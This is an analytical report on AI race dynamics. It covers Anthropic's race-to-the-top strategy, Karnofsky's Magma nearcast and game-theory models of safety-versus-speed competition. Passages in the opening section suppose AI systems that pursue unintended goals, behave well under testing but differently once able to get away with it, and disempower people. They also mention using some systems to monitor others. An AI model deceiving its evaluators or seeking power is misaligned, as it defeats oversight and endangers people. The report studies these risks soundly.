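# Can a safety-focused AI developer stay both cautious and in front?

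## The cautious leader and the race to the top

A small number of companies build the world's most capable AI systems, and they compete for the same customers, researchers and money. Some of their leaders think that systems not far beyond today's could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or because the systems pursue aims that nobody intended. Several plans for getting safely through the period when such systems arrive assume that the leading developer will take the danger seriously and have enough of a head start to slow down when it must. Whether such a developer can exist under such competition is an open question. If it can't, those plans fail, and slowing down will depend on governments or on agreements between companies.

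A cautious leader is a developer that is ahead of its rivals and will give up speed or revenue to reduce risk. Its lead is the time a rival would need to match its best model, whether or not that model has been released. A developer spends its lead when it uses that time for safety work instead of further progress. Its safety tax is the time, money or performance it gives up to make a model safer.

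Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is the main case because it states its strategy openly. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, founded it in 2021 with six other former OpenAI researchers. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* divides the company's founding thesis into two claims. The first is that powerful AI is coming whether or not safety-minded developers work at the frontier, the level of the most capable models, so they should be there. The second is that competition over safety will lead rivals to raise their standards. The second claim could fail even if the first is right, because a safety-minded company might stay at the frontier for years without changing how anyone else behaves.

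The question is also now a practical one. In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that an unchecked race is dangerous, but pointed out that Amodei's own company was winning it and asked whether the industry should be left to police itself.

### The deployment problem

In *Racing through a minefield* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described the "deployment problem" of what a developer should do, and when, once it has or nearly has AI powerful enough to be both dangerous and decisive. He pictured runners crossing a minefield in which a single mine endangers them all. A developer that hurries may cause a catastrophe itself, but if it holds back, someone less careful may cause one instead. Even if it builds a system that is both powerful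 and safe, it has to decide what to do about others who may still be working on dangerous ones.

A low safety tax does not solve this problem. Karnofsky supposed that a safe system might take only about 10 percent more effort than an equally powerful dangerous one, and he still found the outlook nerve-wracking because so many developers might not make the extra effort. He also thought that making a system safe enough to sell could take much less work than making it safe enough to rule out disaster. A model may behave well in every situation its buyers try, then act differently once it has the power to get away with it.

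Karnofsky examined the problem in more detail through what he calls nearcasting, which means answering strategic questions by assuming that the key events happen soon, in a world much like today's. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), he imagines a leading company named Magma. Magma has good reason to think that within a year it can build transformative AI, roughly, systems that could do nearly all the work of advancing science and technology. It also has between six months and two years before there is much chance of anyone else deploying such a system.

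Magma has to balance what Karnofsky calls action risk and inaction risk. Action risk is the chance that Magma trains and deploys a system with unintended goals, which then finds a way to disempower people. Inaction risk is the chance that Magma refrains and a less careful company goes ahead. Magma therefore uses its months of lead time for safety work. It tries to train its systems to be honest and accept correction, tests them in situations unlike their training, uses some systems to check others, looks for ways to read their internal states, and searches for security holes that a misbehaving system could exploit. If the evidence indicates that none of this is working, Magma uses that evidence to argue for slowing AI development everywhere.

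The whole scenario depends on those months, which Karnofsky stipulates. He does not argue that a real leader would have them, and his exercise does not require him to. But the plan also needs a lead later. Once Magma has safe systems, it deploys them to patch software, watch for dangerous activity and speed up safety research. This protects people only if those systems, with the people and resources behind them, are at least as powerful as the less safe systems that others might deploy. Karnofsky calls this a moving target and allows for many rounds of it, so Magma has to use some of its lead and still have some left. A recognised lead would also help Magma bargain, since rivals have more reason to strike a deal with the company that looks likely to get there first.

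The minefield post's approach requires only that cautious developers and governments can together contain the incautious ones, and the nearcasting series adds an imaginary international agency that monitors projects and can press for dangerous ones to stop. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*, a reply to the Magma posts, goes further toward cooperation. It proposes that the leading developers agree in advance to deploy whichever system is best aligned (most reliably does what people intend), no matter who built it. Magma might then have to hold back a fairly safe system of its own. The reply draws on Karnofsky's own view that people put too much weight on who develops the technology first and too little on relieving the pressure to compete.

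But agreements need willing partners. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky rejected the common picture of AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would like to slow down but feels forced to race. If he is right, some developers race because they want to, and few will accept an offer to slow down together. A careful developer would then need a longer lead, or help from governments, to do what Magma does. Karnofsky had by then joined Anthropic, whose president, Daniela Amodei, is his wife.

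Magma also needs good judgement about itself. In principle, it should deploy a system when holding back is riskier than going ahead. But Karnofsky admitted that a company could easily persuade itself that its own systems were safer and that it should therefore go first.

### How the race to the top works

In the Magma scenario, the leader is careful but its rivals may not be. The race to the top is a theory about how to change those rivals. In the opposite, a race to the bottom, each developer cuts safety because it expects the others to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) presented Anthropic's strategy as a middle way between leaving AI to others and building it recklessly. The company would show that a developer can build carefully and succeed commercially, and so get AI companies to compete on safety. Amodei explained how this is supposed to happen in his November follow-up,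 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

The race to the top works partly through other companies adopting techniques that Anthropic develops and publishes for shaping a model's behaviour or preventing misuse. The founders had this in mind early. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, an interview from the company's first years, Daniela Amodei discussed the work of its interpretability team, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. She said the team had released software tools and about 15 hours of video alongside a research paper because Anthropic hoped other organisations would adopt the work and expand on it. Dario Amodei added that it would be bad if this kind of research depended for too long on one team.

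Rivals readily copy a safety technique when it also improves the product. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) mentions a long-running debate over whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, "really" was safety research, given that it also makes money. Anthropic concluded that it was. Rivals had a commercial reason to use that method whatever they thought about the risk of catastrophe. They have no such reason to copy practices that only delay a release, and those practices matter most to a plan like Magma's.

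Recruitment is the channel Amodei describes most fully. He writes that many people have joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, which he calls X. When such a candidate accepts an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the press. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it is decentralised and mostly implicit, and he thinks people underestimate it for that reason.

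This is a chief executive's account of his own company, and he names neither a practice nor a rival that copied one. It is still plausible, because good AI researchers are scarce and a company that loses several of them over the same issue will probably notice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the dynamic but worries that candidates may cite X because they want to fit in at Anthropic, and that other companies may then overestimate how much X matters to recruits. Even if rivals take an interest in X, they may not adopt it, or they may adopt something easier that looks like X to a job candidate.

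The last way a cautious leader can influence the industry is through the public. Amodei expects society to oversee the technology better when a developer shares detailed analyses of the risks its systems pose. This can work even if rivals feel no pressure to follow the leader's example, because lawmakers who have read one company's account of what can go wrong are better able to demand the same account from the rest.

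*Don't rely on a race to the top* grants that competition produces some safety improvements, because customers complain when a model is untrustworthy and companies hurry to fix it. But this pressure does not ensure that every relevant developer adopts safe enough practices, a challenge the essay calls the "adoption problem". The essay acknowledges that Anthropic has never claimed the race to the top is sufficient, and it argues for regulation to raise the minimum standard. Its argument is stronger when combined with Karnofsky's. Customers reward the kind of safety they can see, which may fall well short of the kind that prevents a catastrophe. Making the average developer safer also does not help much if one developer keeps racing ahead unsafely.

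### Getting there first is a different plan

Amodei says outright that the race to the top does not mean careful developers should build safe AI before careless ones build the unsafe kind, though people often read it that way. The distinction affects what counts as evidence that the strategy is working. A plan to make rivals behave better should be judged by how they behave, and it could succeed with Anthropic in second place. A plan to arrive first would be judged only by the order of arrival, so rivals' recklessness would not matter as long as they were slow, and anything that helped them catch up would be a loss.

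Anthropic's public reasoning contains both ideas. In the same essay, Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is an argument about order of arrival. *When AI builds itself*, published by the company's Anthropic Institute in 2026, warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it simply lets the least cautious developers catch up. This is Magma's inaction risk. One critical reader paraphrased Anthropic's position as not knowing how to solve the alignment problem but racing ahead anyway, because otherwise someone less cautious will. The paraphrase is unkind, but the argument does give a careful developer a reason to keep going at any level of danger, provided it thinks its rivals are worse. Amodei does set a limit, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

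He also concedes what he calls a real tension. The race to the top works better for the leading company, which can pull harder on the others, but being ahead also accelerates the field. A footnote adds that the strategy still works from behind, though it is less effective. Mowshowitz uses this concession to argue that by racing toward superintelligence in order to lead on safety as well, Anthropic induces other companies to run both races. Someone who thinks Anthropic's standards are adequate may accept that tradeoff, but Mowshowitz thinks they are "woefully inadequate" and considers it a bad one, especially because a company can set an example from second place or from a tie for first.

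The case for leading depends on whether first place gives enough additional influence over second to justify how much faster everyone moves as a result. Amodei doesn't estimate either quantity. He does say that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall. Mowshowitz considers the record more mixed, writing that the company sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage and sometimes does not.

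### From near the frontier to the front

Anthropic once described its position differently. In the early Future of Life Institute interview, Daniela Amodei said the company was pursuing its mission primarily through research, and that this could also include deploying systems "down the road."

By March 2023 Anthropic was deploying Claude, and it explained why a safety company needed large models. It argued that larger models differ in kind from smaller ones, that some safety methods work only on them, and that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level. It also held that safety research must not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems "far behind the frontier." Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish its capabilities research because it did not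 want to speed up progress. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and it began deployment once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This reasoning does not require a developer to be first, since research on frontier models can be done from slightly behind.

Some people who talked with Amodei in that period understood him to be promising more. The essayist Gwern Branwen, recalling a conversation in October 2022, described a policy of building frontier models for research while releasing only second-best ones to the public. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly came away with the same impression. Some Anthropic employees have since said that this was a priority at the time but never an explicit commitment. In September 2023 the company published the first version of its safety framework,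 the Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. The framework made further scaling conditional on those safeguards, a condition a developer can meet whether or not it leads the field. Six months later Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as an advance on the best models then available.

Anthropic's case for being at the frontier changed as its position in the race did. In 2023 it said it needed to be near the frontier to study dangerous systems. By 2026 it also described leading as an asset, because, as Amodei's November essay argued, a company at the front has more power to raise other developers' standards. Each reason for being near the front requires a different position. Studying dangerous systems requires a model close to the best. Influencing rivals requires success they can see, and the influence grows with that success.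 Magma's plan requires a lead of months, which a company can lack even if it meets the other two requirements.

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that the whole industry deliberately limit how fast frontier capabilities advance, an approach called pacing. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to help build their successors. The end point of that process is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little or no human direction. He thought that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

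The proposal had three steps. Anthropic committed itself alone to the first, embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors working inside a developer with access like an employee's. Limits on speed were part of the other two steps, which require coordination across the industry and then between governments. He argued that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage." A developer that makes a unilateral commitment, a promise it keeps whatever its rivals do, has no such assurance. By November he was describing further voluntary steps by Anthropic, and the company did hold some work back during 2026, but his main remedy for the pace of AI does not require the leader to give up its lead unilaterally.

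### Two ways to fail

A cautious developer can fail by falling behind, or by staying in front but becoming less cautious. In the Wiblin interview, Karnofsky argued that Anthropic was successfully walking the "thin line" of racing to win. That was an insider's judgement in mid-2025, and outsiders can check it only against certain kinds of evidence.

The first failure is a loss that follows from caution. It would count if a developer delayed a model, restricted its use or diverted computing power to safety work, and a rival then overtook it and kept the customers, investors or researchers it had won. A fall in the rankings after a bad training run would not count, and neither would a few weeks in second place. The damage depends on the developer's plan. A close second can still do frontier research and set an example, but Magma in second place would have no lead time to use for safety. Public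 rankings are an imperfect guide because companies may not have shown their strongest models to anyone outside.

The second failure is harder to spot because the company looks healthy throughout. The clearest sign would be that the developer loosens a rule just as it starts to constrain the company, then trains or releases something the old rule would have forbidden. Other signs would be shrinking time for safety tests and staff who resign and say the company put launch dates ahead of safety work. A company may also drop a rule because it was a bad one, and Anthropic defends its February 2026 rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy partly on that ground. Such a revision differs from a retreat if the new rule still stops the company from doing something it would otherwise profit from.

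A developer with a comfortable lead can be careful without risking its position, so its care is weak evidence of what it would do under pressure. Stronger evidence would be a leader that gives up weeks or months while a competitor is closing in, uses the time for safety work that changes what it builds or releases, and is still at or near the front when it resumes. One such episode would show that a developer can be both cautious and in front. A plan that depends on this would need support from several episodes, with the leader giving up more as the systems become more dangerous.

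A developer could pass both parts of the test without changing the rest of the industry. The race-to-the-top theory also requires that rivals adopt practices that require some sacrifice, and that they do so because of what the cautious developer did, not because of a new law or an accident of their own. This report therefore considers OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI both as possible cautious leaders and as companies whose practices Anthropic says it can improve.

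## What formal models of AI races predict

Whether a developer can be cautious and stay in front depends partly on how its rivals react when it slows down. Game theorists have modeled that reaction. Their models contain almost no data about real companies, so they can't show whether a cautious leader exists today. They can show how cautious a leader can be and still stay in front under stated assumptions, and which assumptions leave very little room for caution. In most models, the leader's good intentions matter less than how close its rivals are and how badly they want to win.

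### How much safety a lead can buy

Many later papers extend the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

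A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader's capability exceeds its nearest rival's by D. One unit of D is the capability a team gives up by going from no precautions to complete safety, so a lead of 0.2 would offset a fifth of that loss.

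If the leader chooses safety level s, the rival can overtake it only by going just below s − D. The rival would then win, with a payoff of about s − D, which is its chance of avoiding a disaster. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect (1 − e)s. The rival therefore undercuts the leader unless

s − D ≤ (1 − e)s.

This simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1, which matches the paper's result. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later reached the same expression as a special case of a more general model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023).

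With a lead of 0.2, the formula gives these results:

| Rival's enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

At maximum enmity, the leader can take precautions worth at most its lead. At an enmity of 0.4, it can take precautions worth two and a half times its lead, because the rival would rather lose to a fairly safe team than win with a much more dangerous system. At 0.2, the leader can be completely safe.

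A leader that chooses a higher safety level than the formula allows raises the chance of disaster, which is an example of Karnofsky's inaction risk. In the middle row, if the leader raises its safety from 0.5 to 0.6, the rival can win with a safety level just under 0.4, which is worth more to it than the 0.36 it expects from losing. The rival therefore wins, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 percent to about 60 percent.

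The leader's own enmity does not appear in the derivation, so if the two teams had different levels of enmity, the e in the formula would be the rival's. A selfish leader and a conscientious one would both choose 0.5, since both want the highest safety level that still wins. This result is uncomfortable for a developer like Anthropic because it implies that a safety-minded company in front would be no safer than any other company with the same lead.

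The model also assumes that everyone agrees about the danger, but a cautious leader's rivals may well think the leader exaggerates it. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider that case, but it is easy to add. Suppose the rival believes every risk is only three-quarters of its true size. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the rival now expects a payoff of 0.475 from undercutting the leader's safety and 0.375 from losing, so the leader can no longer hold its safety at 0.5. It has to drop to 0.2, where even a rival that takes no precautions can't catch up. The chance of disaster is then 80 percent, the same as with maximum enmity, so this modest disagreement about risk removes everything the leader had gained from its rival's restraint.

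### More rivals and better information

To find the average risk across many possible races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill decides most races and a team gains little by skimping on safety. They then compare teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. For µ = 2 and maximum enmity, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

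| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in this model because it shrinks the leader's average lead. The average gap between the top two teams is µ/3 with two teams and µ/6 with five, and the leader can give up only that much ground for safety before it falls behind. But if teams know only their own capability and µ is high enough, extra teams can make the race safer. Only weak teams take big risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field.

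More surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about where they stand in the race. A team that can't tell whether it is ahead may be cutting corners on safety in a race it would have won anyway, whereas a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a clear reason to cut them.

How far this result holds depends on how much luck affects the race. In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins. Research is less predictable than that, so Emery-Xu and colleagues give the higher-scoring team only a better chance of winning, by an amount that depends on what they call decisiveness. Their model becomes the original one when decisiveness is very high. If it is very low, the outcome is close to a coin toss, so cutting corners gains almost nothing and both sides choose full safety.

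They also find that openness about capabilities can reduce risk. Two rivals may compete less if they discover that they are far apart, or more if they discover that they are close. In one of their worked examples, with enmity at 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy until decisiveness reaches about 6. They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built quickly in response. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. An AI developer that overestimates a rival's unreleased models could make the same mistake and sacrifice safety unnecessarily.

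The models described so far assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax that assumption too, and find that the race becomes more dangerous the more the total risk depends on the loser's precautions. If a careless company in second place can also cause a catastrophe, a cautious leader that gives up speed gets only part of the protection it hoped for.

A larger lead always makes the leader safer in the original model, but not in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, where players can wait and learn more about a technology before they use it. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard avoids risky technology unless it catches up. But if hostility is high and the laggard is fairly close, it gambles on risky technology, and the shared danger falls if it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives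 Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency among people playing a race game. The worst lead to have may therefore be one large enough to provoke a rival but too small to discourage it.

These models describe states competing over military technology. Companies may mind losing to each other less than hostile governments do, though possibly more than outsiders assume if they expect the winner to take most of a very large market.

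### When cutting corners spreads

The teams in these models calculate their best move. A careless approach could also take over an industry without this calculation, because developers copy whoever is doing well. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists AI races as an "environmental/structural" cause of catastrophe, separate from malicious use and accidents. An evolutionary model can show how a race might spread carelessness among developers who would all prefer a safe outcome.

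*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which players compete in pairs to complete a fixed number of development steps and win a large prize. A SAFE player pays a cost at each step and moves at speed 1. An UNSAFE player pays nothing and moves at a faster speed, v, but with probability p loses everything it has earned. Players also earn income along the way, and customers may find out about unsafe work and reject the product. From time to time, a player compares its results with another's and may copy that player's strategy, which is more likely when the other player's advantage is larger.

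When the race is short and the prize is large, the income and costs along the way hardly matter. Suppose unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development (v = 1.5) and ends in disaster 60 percent of the time (p = 0.6). The table shows a player's average winnings per step, measured in units of the prize divided by the number of steps a safe player needs.

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
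|---|---|---|
| Safe player | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe player | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Two safe players split the prize and get 0.5 each. An unsafe player beats a safe one, and its speed raises its average winnings to 1.5, but it keeps them only 40 percent of the time, so it gets 0.6 on average. Two unsafe players split that 0.6 and get 0.3 each. Both players do better if both are safe than if both are unsafe, but each does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does.

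In general, everyone being safe is better than everyone cutting corners when 1 > (1 − p)v, or p > 1 − 1/v. Copying favours the safe strategy only when a safe player does better on average against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires p > 1 − 1/(3v). The paper calls the range between these two values the dilemma zone, where safety is best for the group but copying favours cutting corners. At v = 1.5, the zone runs from a 33 percent to a 78 percent chance of disaster, so corner-cutting can spread through the whole population even when it leads to disaster 75 percent of the time.

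Within the zone, the game is a true prisoner's dilemma up to a 67 percent chance of disaster, so a player gains by cutting corners even if it knows its rival won't. Above 67 percent, a player no longer gains by cutting corners against a safe rival. Corner-cutting still spreads, because a safe player that meets an unsafe one gets nothing, but two developers that trusted each other could both stay safe without enforcement. Karnofsky's doubts about the prisoner's dilemma, described in the first section, concern what developers want. In this model, even developers that all want safety may need assurance about each other before they can stay safe without losing out.

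At risk levels below that zone, carelessness is better for the group as well, because the risk is small compared with the gain in speed. Han and colleagues call this the innovation zone. Its size depends on counting only the players' winnings. Including the harm from a catastrophe that affected billions of outsiders would make the innovation zone much smaller.

The model also includes a player that starts out safe and then copies its opponent's last move. Such strategies often sustain cooperation in long games, but they barely change the result in a short race. By the time the safe player retaliates, the other has gained a lead it won't lose. With more than two players in each race, the dilemma zone grows and the zone where safety prevails unaided disappears, because one unsafe player is enough to beat the safe ones.

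All these players are equally well connected. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed them in networks where a few players have many connections and most have few. Unsafe behaviour fell in almost all the conditions they tried, in both short and long races. A regular grid, in which everyone has the same number of neighbours, made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that regulators could influence a whole population by focusing on a well-connected minority.

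This result gives at most limited support to the race to the top, in which the cautious leader would be the well-connected player that others copy. Players in the model differ in their connections, but none starts with better technology. The simulations also used 100 to about 1,000 players, each competing only with its neighbours. At the AI frontier, a handful of companies all compete with one another, which is closer to the original set-up, where safety fares worse. With so few companies, the beliefs of a few executives may also matter more than any average tendency to copy success.

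### Slowing down while rivals watch

A real developer can slow down, see what its rivals do and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can do this at any moment. Each chooses a development speed between zero and one. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed g, whatever the firms do. While the more capable firm's capability exceeds the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

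The outcome depends on how large that risk is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, and permanent pacing is not. If the risk is above (1 − g)α, only permanent pacing is an equilibrium. Between these values, both are. With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half the maximum speed (g = 0.5), this middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. Within it, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, and both may end up racing when both would have preferred to pace.

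In the pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind keeps racing. The leader stops or slows until the follower catches up, and then the two advance together only as fast as safety allows. This is more hopeful than the earlier models because the leader can slow down in its own interest, but doing so uses up its entire lead. Karnofsky's Magma needs to keep some of its lead. If it paced this way, it would from then on depend on its rival's restraint.

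A small difference in payoff can be enough to keep the leader from slowing down. In one example, the leader starts slightly ahead and exactly at the safety threshold, with a risk of 0.9, inside the middle range. If its rival will pace after drawing level, the leader slows down and both stay safe. If the rival will race regardless, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 from slowing down and 0.3448 from racing. The leader gives up a permanently safe path over a difference of less than 2 percent, because the safety it could achieve alone would be temporary. If safety has already fallen far enough behind, the leader races even against a rival willing to pace, because waiting for the threshold to catch up would reduce its payoff too much. A company that plans to slow down later may find that doing so is no longer in its interest.

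Fudenberg and Koh also let the firms hide progress until they release a model. A firm can then break an agreement and build a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range of risk, pacing may last only if the delay between building a model and revealing it is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh point out that embedded evaluators could shorten this delay, which supports Amodei's choice of them as a first step.

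This result is compatible with the finding that information makes races more dangerous, because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to what they learn later. When firms can respond, information lets each one slow down on the condition that the other does. The second case is closer to the AI industry, where companies release models repeatedly and watch each other closely. Without any prospect of a conditional agreement, information could still have the harmful effect that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

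Recent models seldom include a leader that cares more about safety than its rivals do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players who learn about safety at the same rate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Its model gives one player a head start but assigns the same safety level to any player that races. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) comes closest, modeling what happens when one of three equal labs restrains itself.

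In Gan's model, each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. The more it devotes, the sooner its AI surpasses human scientists, which improves the lab's odds of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. Racing labs devote half their computing power to this research, reach that point in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. These figures are inputs, which Gan either assumed or took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. From them, the model calculates that under a common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff, the labs would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6 percent.

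If one lab alone follows that rule, its two rivals cut their research from 50 percent of computing power to 35 percent, and the risk falls only from 75 percent to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction achieved when the rule binds all three labs. Gan's formulas also imply that the restrained lab would arrive about four years after its rivals and that its chance of winning would drop from one in three to about one in a hundred. If the lab instead makes a milder cut, to 10 percent of its computing power, it ends up about ten months behind its rivals and still has roughly a one-in-five chance of winning, but the risk falls only to 68 percent.

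In this model, one careful lab therefore makes everyone somewhat safer, partly because its rivals feel less pressure. That is a larger benefit than is possible in Armstrong's model, but the lab achieves it by falling behind. The lab starts level with its rivals, so the model doesn't show what a lab with a one-year lead could do. The model also fixes everyone's safety research at 5 percent of computing power. A leader that used its pause to make discoveries and shared them might achieve more than a lab that only slows down.

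### What would rescue the cautious leader

The most effective change is to make winning less valuable compared with losing. In the D/e formula, halving the rival's enmity doubles the leader's safety for a given lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows how companies might do this by promising in advance to donate a large share of any enormous profits from AI. Losing is then less bad, because part of the winner's profits goes to causes that the loser also values. In the earlier case, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, a pledge of about 63 percent of the profits would raise the leader's safety from 0.5 to 1, assuming companies think giving the money to those causes is 40 percent as bad as a disaster. With maximum enmity, the pledge would have to be about 87 percent.

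In the model, companies would often gain by joining such a scheme, and their incentive is strongest when the race is most dangerous. But in the proposed version, the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a leader can't make this change alone. The winner might also be powerful enough to break its promise.

Customers could have a similar effect by switching readily to a safer model that arrived later. When Gan makes the prize depend half as much on arrival time, the racing labs cut research from 50 to 8 percent of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75 to 49 percent. The finding by Emery-Xu and colleagues about decisiveness is consistent with this, since a small lead in their model is worth less when luck plays a larger part.

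A lower safety tax also helps. In Armstrong's model, complete safety reduces capability by one unit. If it took away only half a unit, the leader could be twice as safe with the same lead, so the leader with a safety level of 0.5 could reach 1. If safety work made the product better, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did, the leader would not have to choose between caution and winning. Safety research that lowers the tax therefore helps a cautious leader even if its rivals never become more careful.

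Some of that gain may be lost. Stafford and colleagues describe risk compensation, in which making a dangerous technology safer encourages rivals to use it when they would otherwise have held back. This can cancel or even reverse the benefit. Gan finds a milder effect, in which labs race faster when safety research becomes more productive, cancelling between 26 and 34 percent of the improvement. Raising the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent also makes them race harder, but the risk still falls from 75 percent to about 54 percent.

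The single finish line also matters, because if winning once brings permanent dominance, nothing a careful company earns along the way can make up for losing. Han and colleagues find that safe strategies do much better in long races, where income from each round outweighs the final prize. There, the chance of being caught matters more than speed, and regulators can even face the problem of companies being too cautious about small risks. Ordinary competition to sell AI products resembles the long race, but a company that expects AI to transform the world within a year or two will think it is in a short one. The same company could be cautious for years and then come under much greater pressure just as its systems became dangerous.

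In the D/e calculation, rivals are less careful when a disaster harms everyone than when it harms only the company that caused it. If a losing rival is unaffected when the leader's system fails, its payoff from losing is 1 − e, however risky the leader is, and the leader can hold its safety at 1 − e + D. For a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, that is 0.8, compared with 0.5 when the disaster is shared. Sharing the danger gives the rival an extra reason to overtake, because a losing rival also suffers from the leader's mistakes. The catastrophes that matter most here would by definition harm more than one company, so the higher safety level does not apply to them.

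The remaining changes rely on agreement. In *The IAEA Solution*, a leader shares some of its discoveries, and in return the laggard gives up one kind of technology. Both sides can have reason to keep this deal without outside enforcement. Gan considers an extreme form of sharing, in which every lab immediately publishes its findings about capabilities. Nobody can then get ahead, and the labs slow to the pace of the common rule. Real publication would be slower and incomplete, and it would reach foreign competitors.

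Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model each lab has as much to gain from racing as before. A binding limit on research would reduce the risk far more than one lab's restraint would. It would also remove much of the need for a cautious leader, since the labs would slow down whether or not the leader was careful.

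## What experiments and other industries show about racing

The formal models make assumptions about how competitors behave. Experiments can test some of these assumptions by paying people to play a race game, and studies of other industries can show how real organisations change their work when rivals are close. None of this evidence comes from frontier AI companies, but it can help explain when competition makes people careless and whether those in front behave differently.

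### People in a race game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 of them completed the study. They played in pairs, and each player represented a company in a race for "technological supremacy." In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned a player more points in that round, whatever the rival did:

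| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

These amounts were small compared with the final prize of 100 points, worth £2, which went to whoever was ahead at the end. Players who tied split it. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Players could see each other's past choices and progress throughout.

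At the end of the race, only a winner could suffer a setback, which would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. The more often it had chosen Unsafe, the more likely a setback was. If it had always chosen Unsafe, the chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The table below shows each player's expected points if both always made the same choice, and what people actually did from the second round onward.

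| Maximum setback risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe share of actual choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

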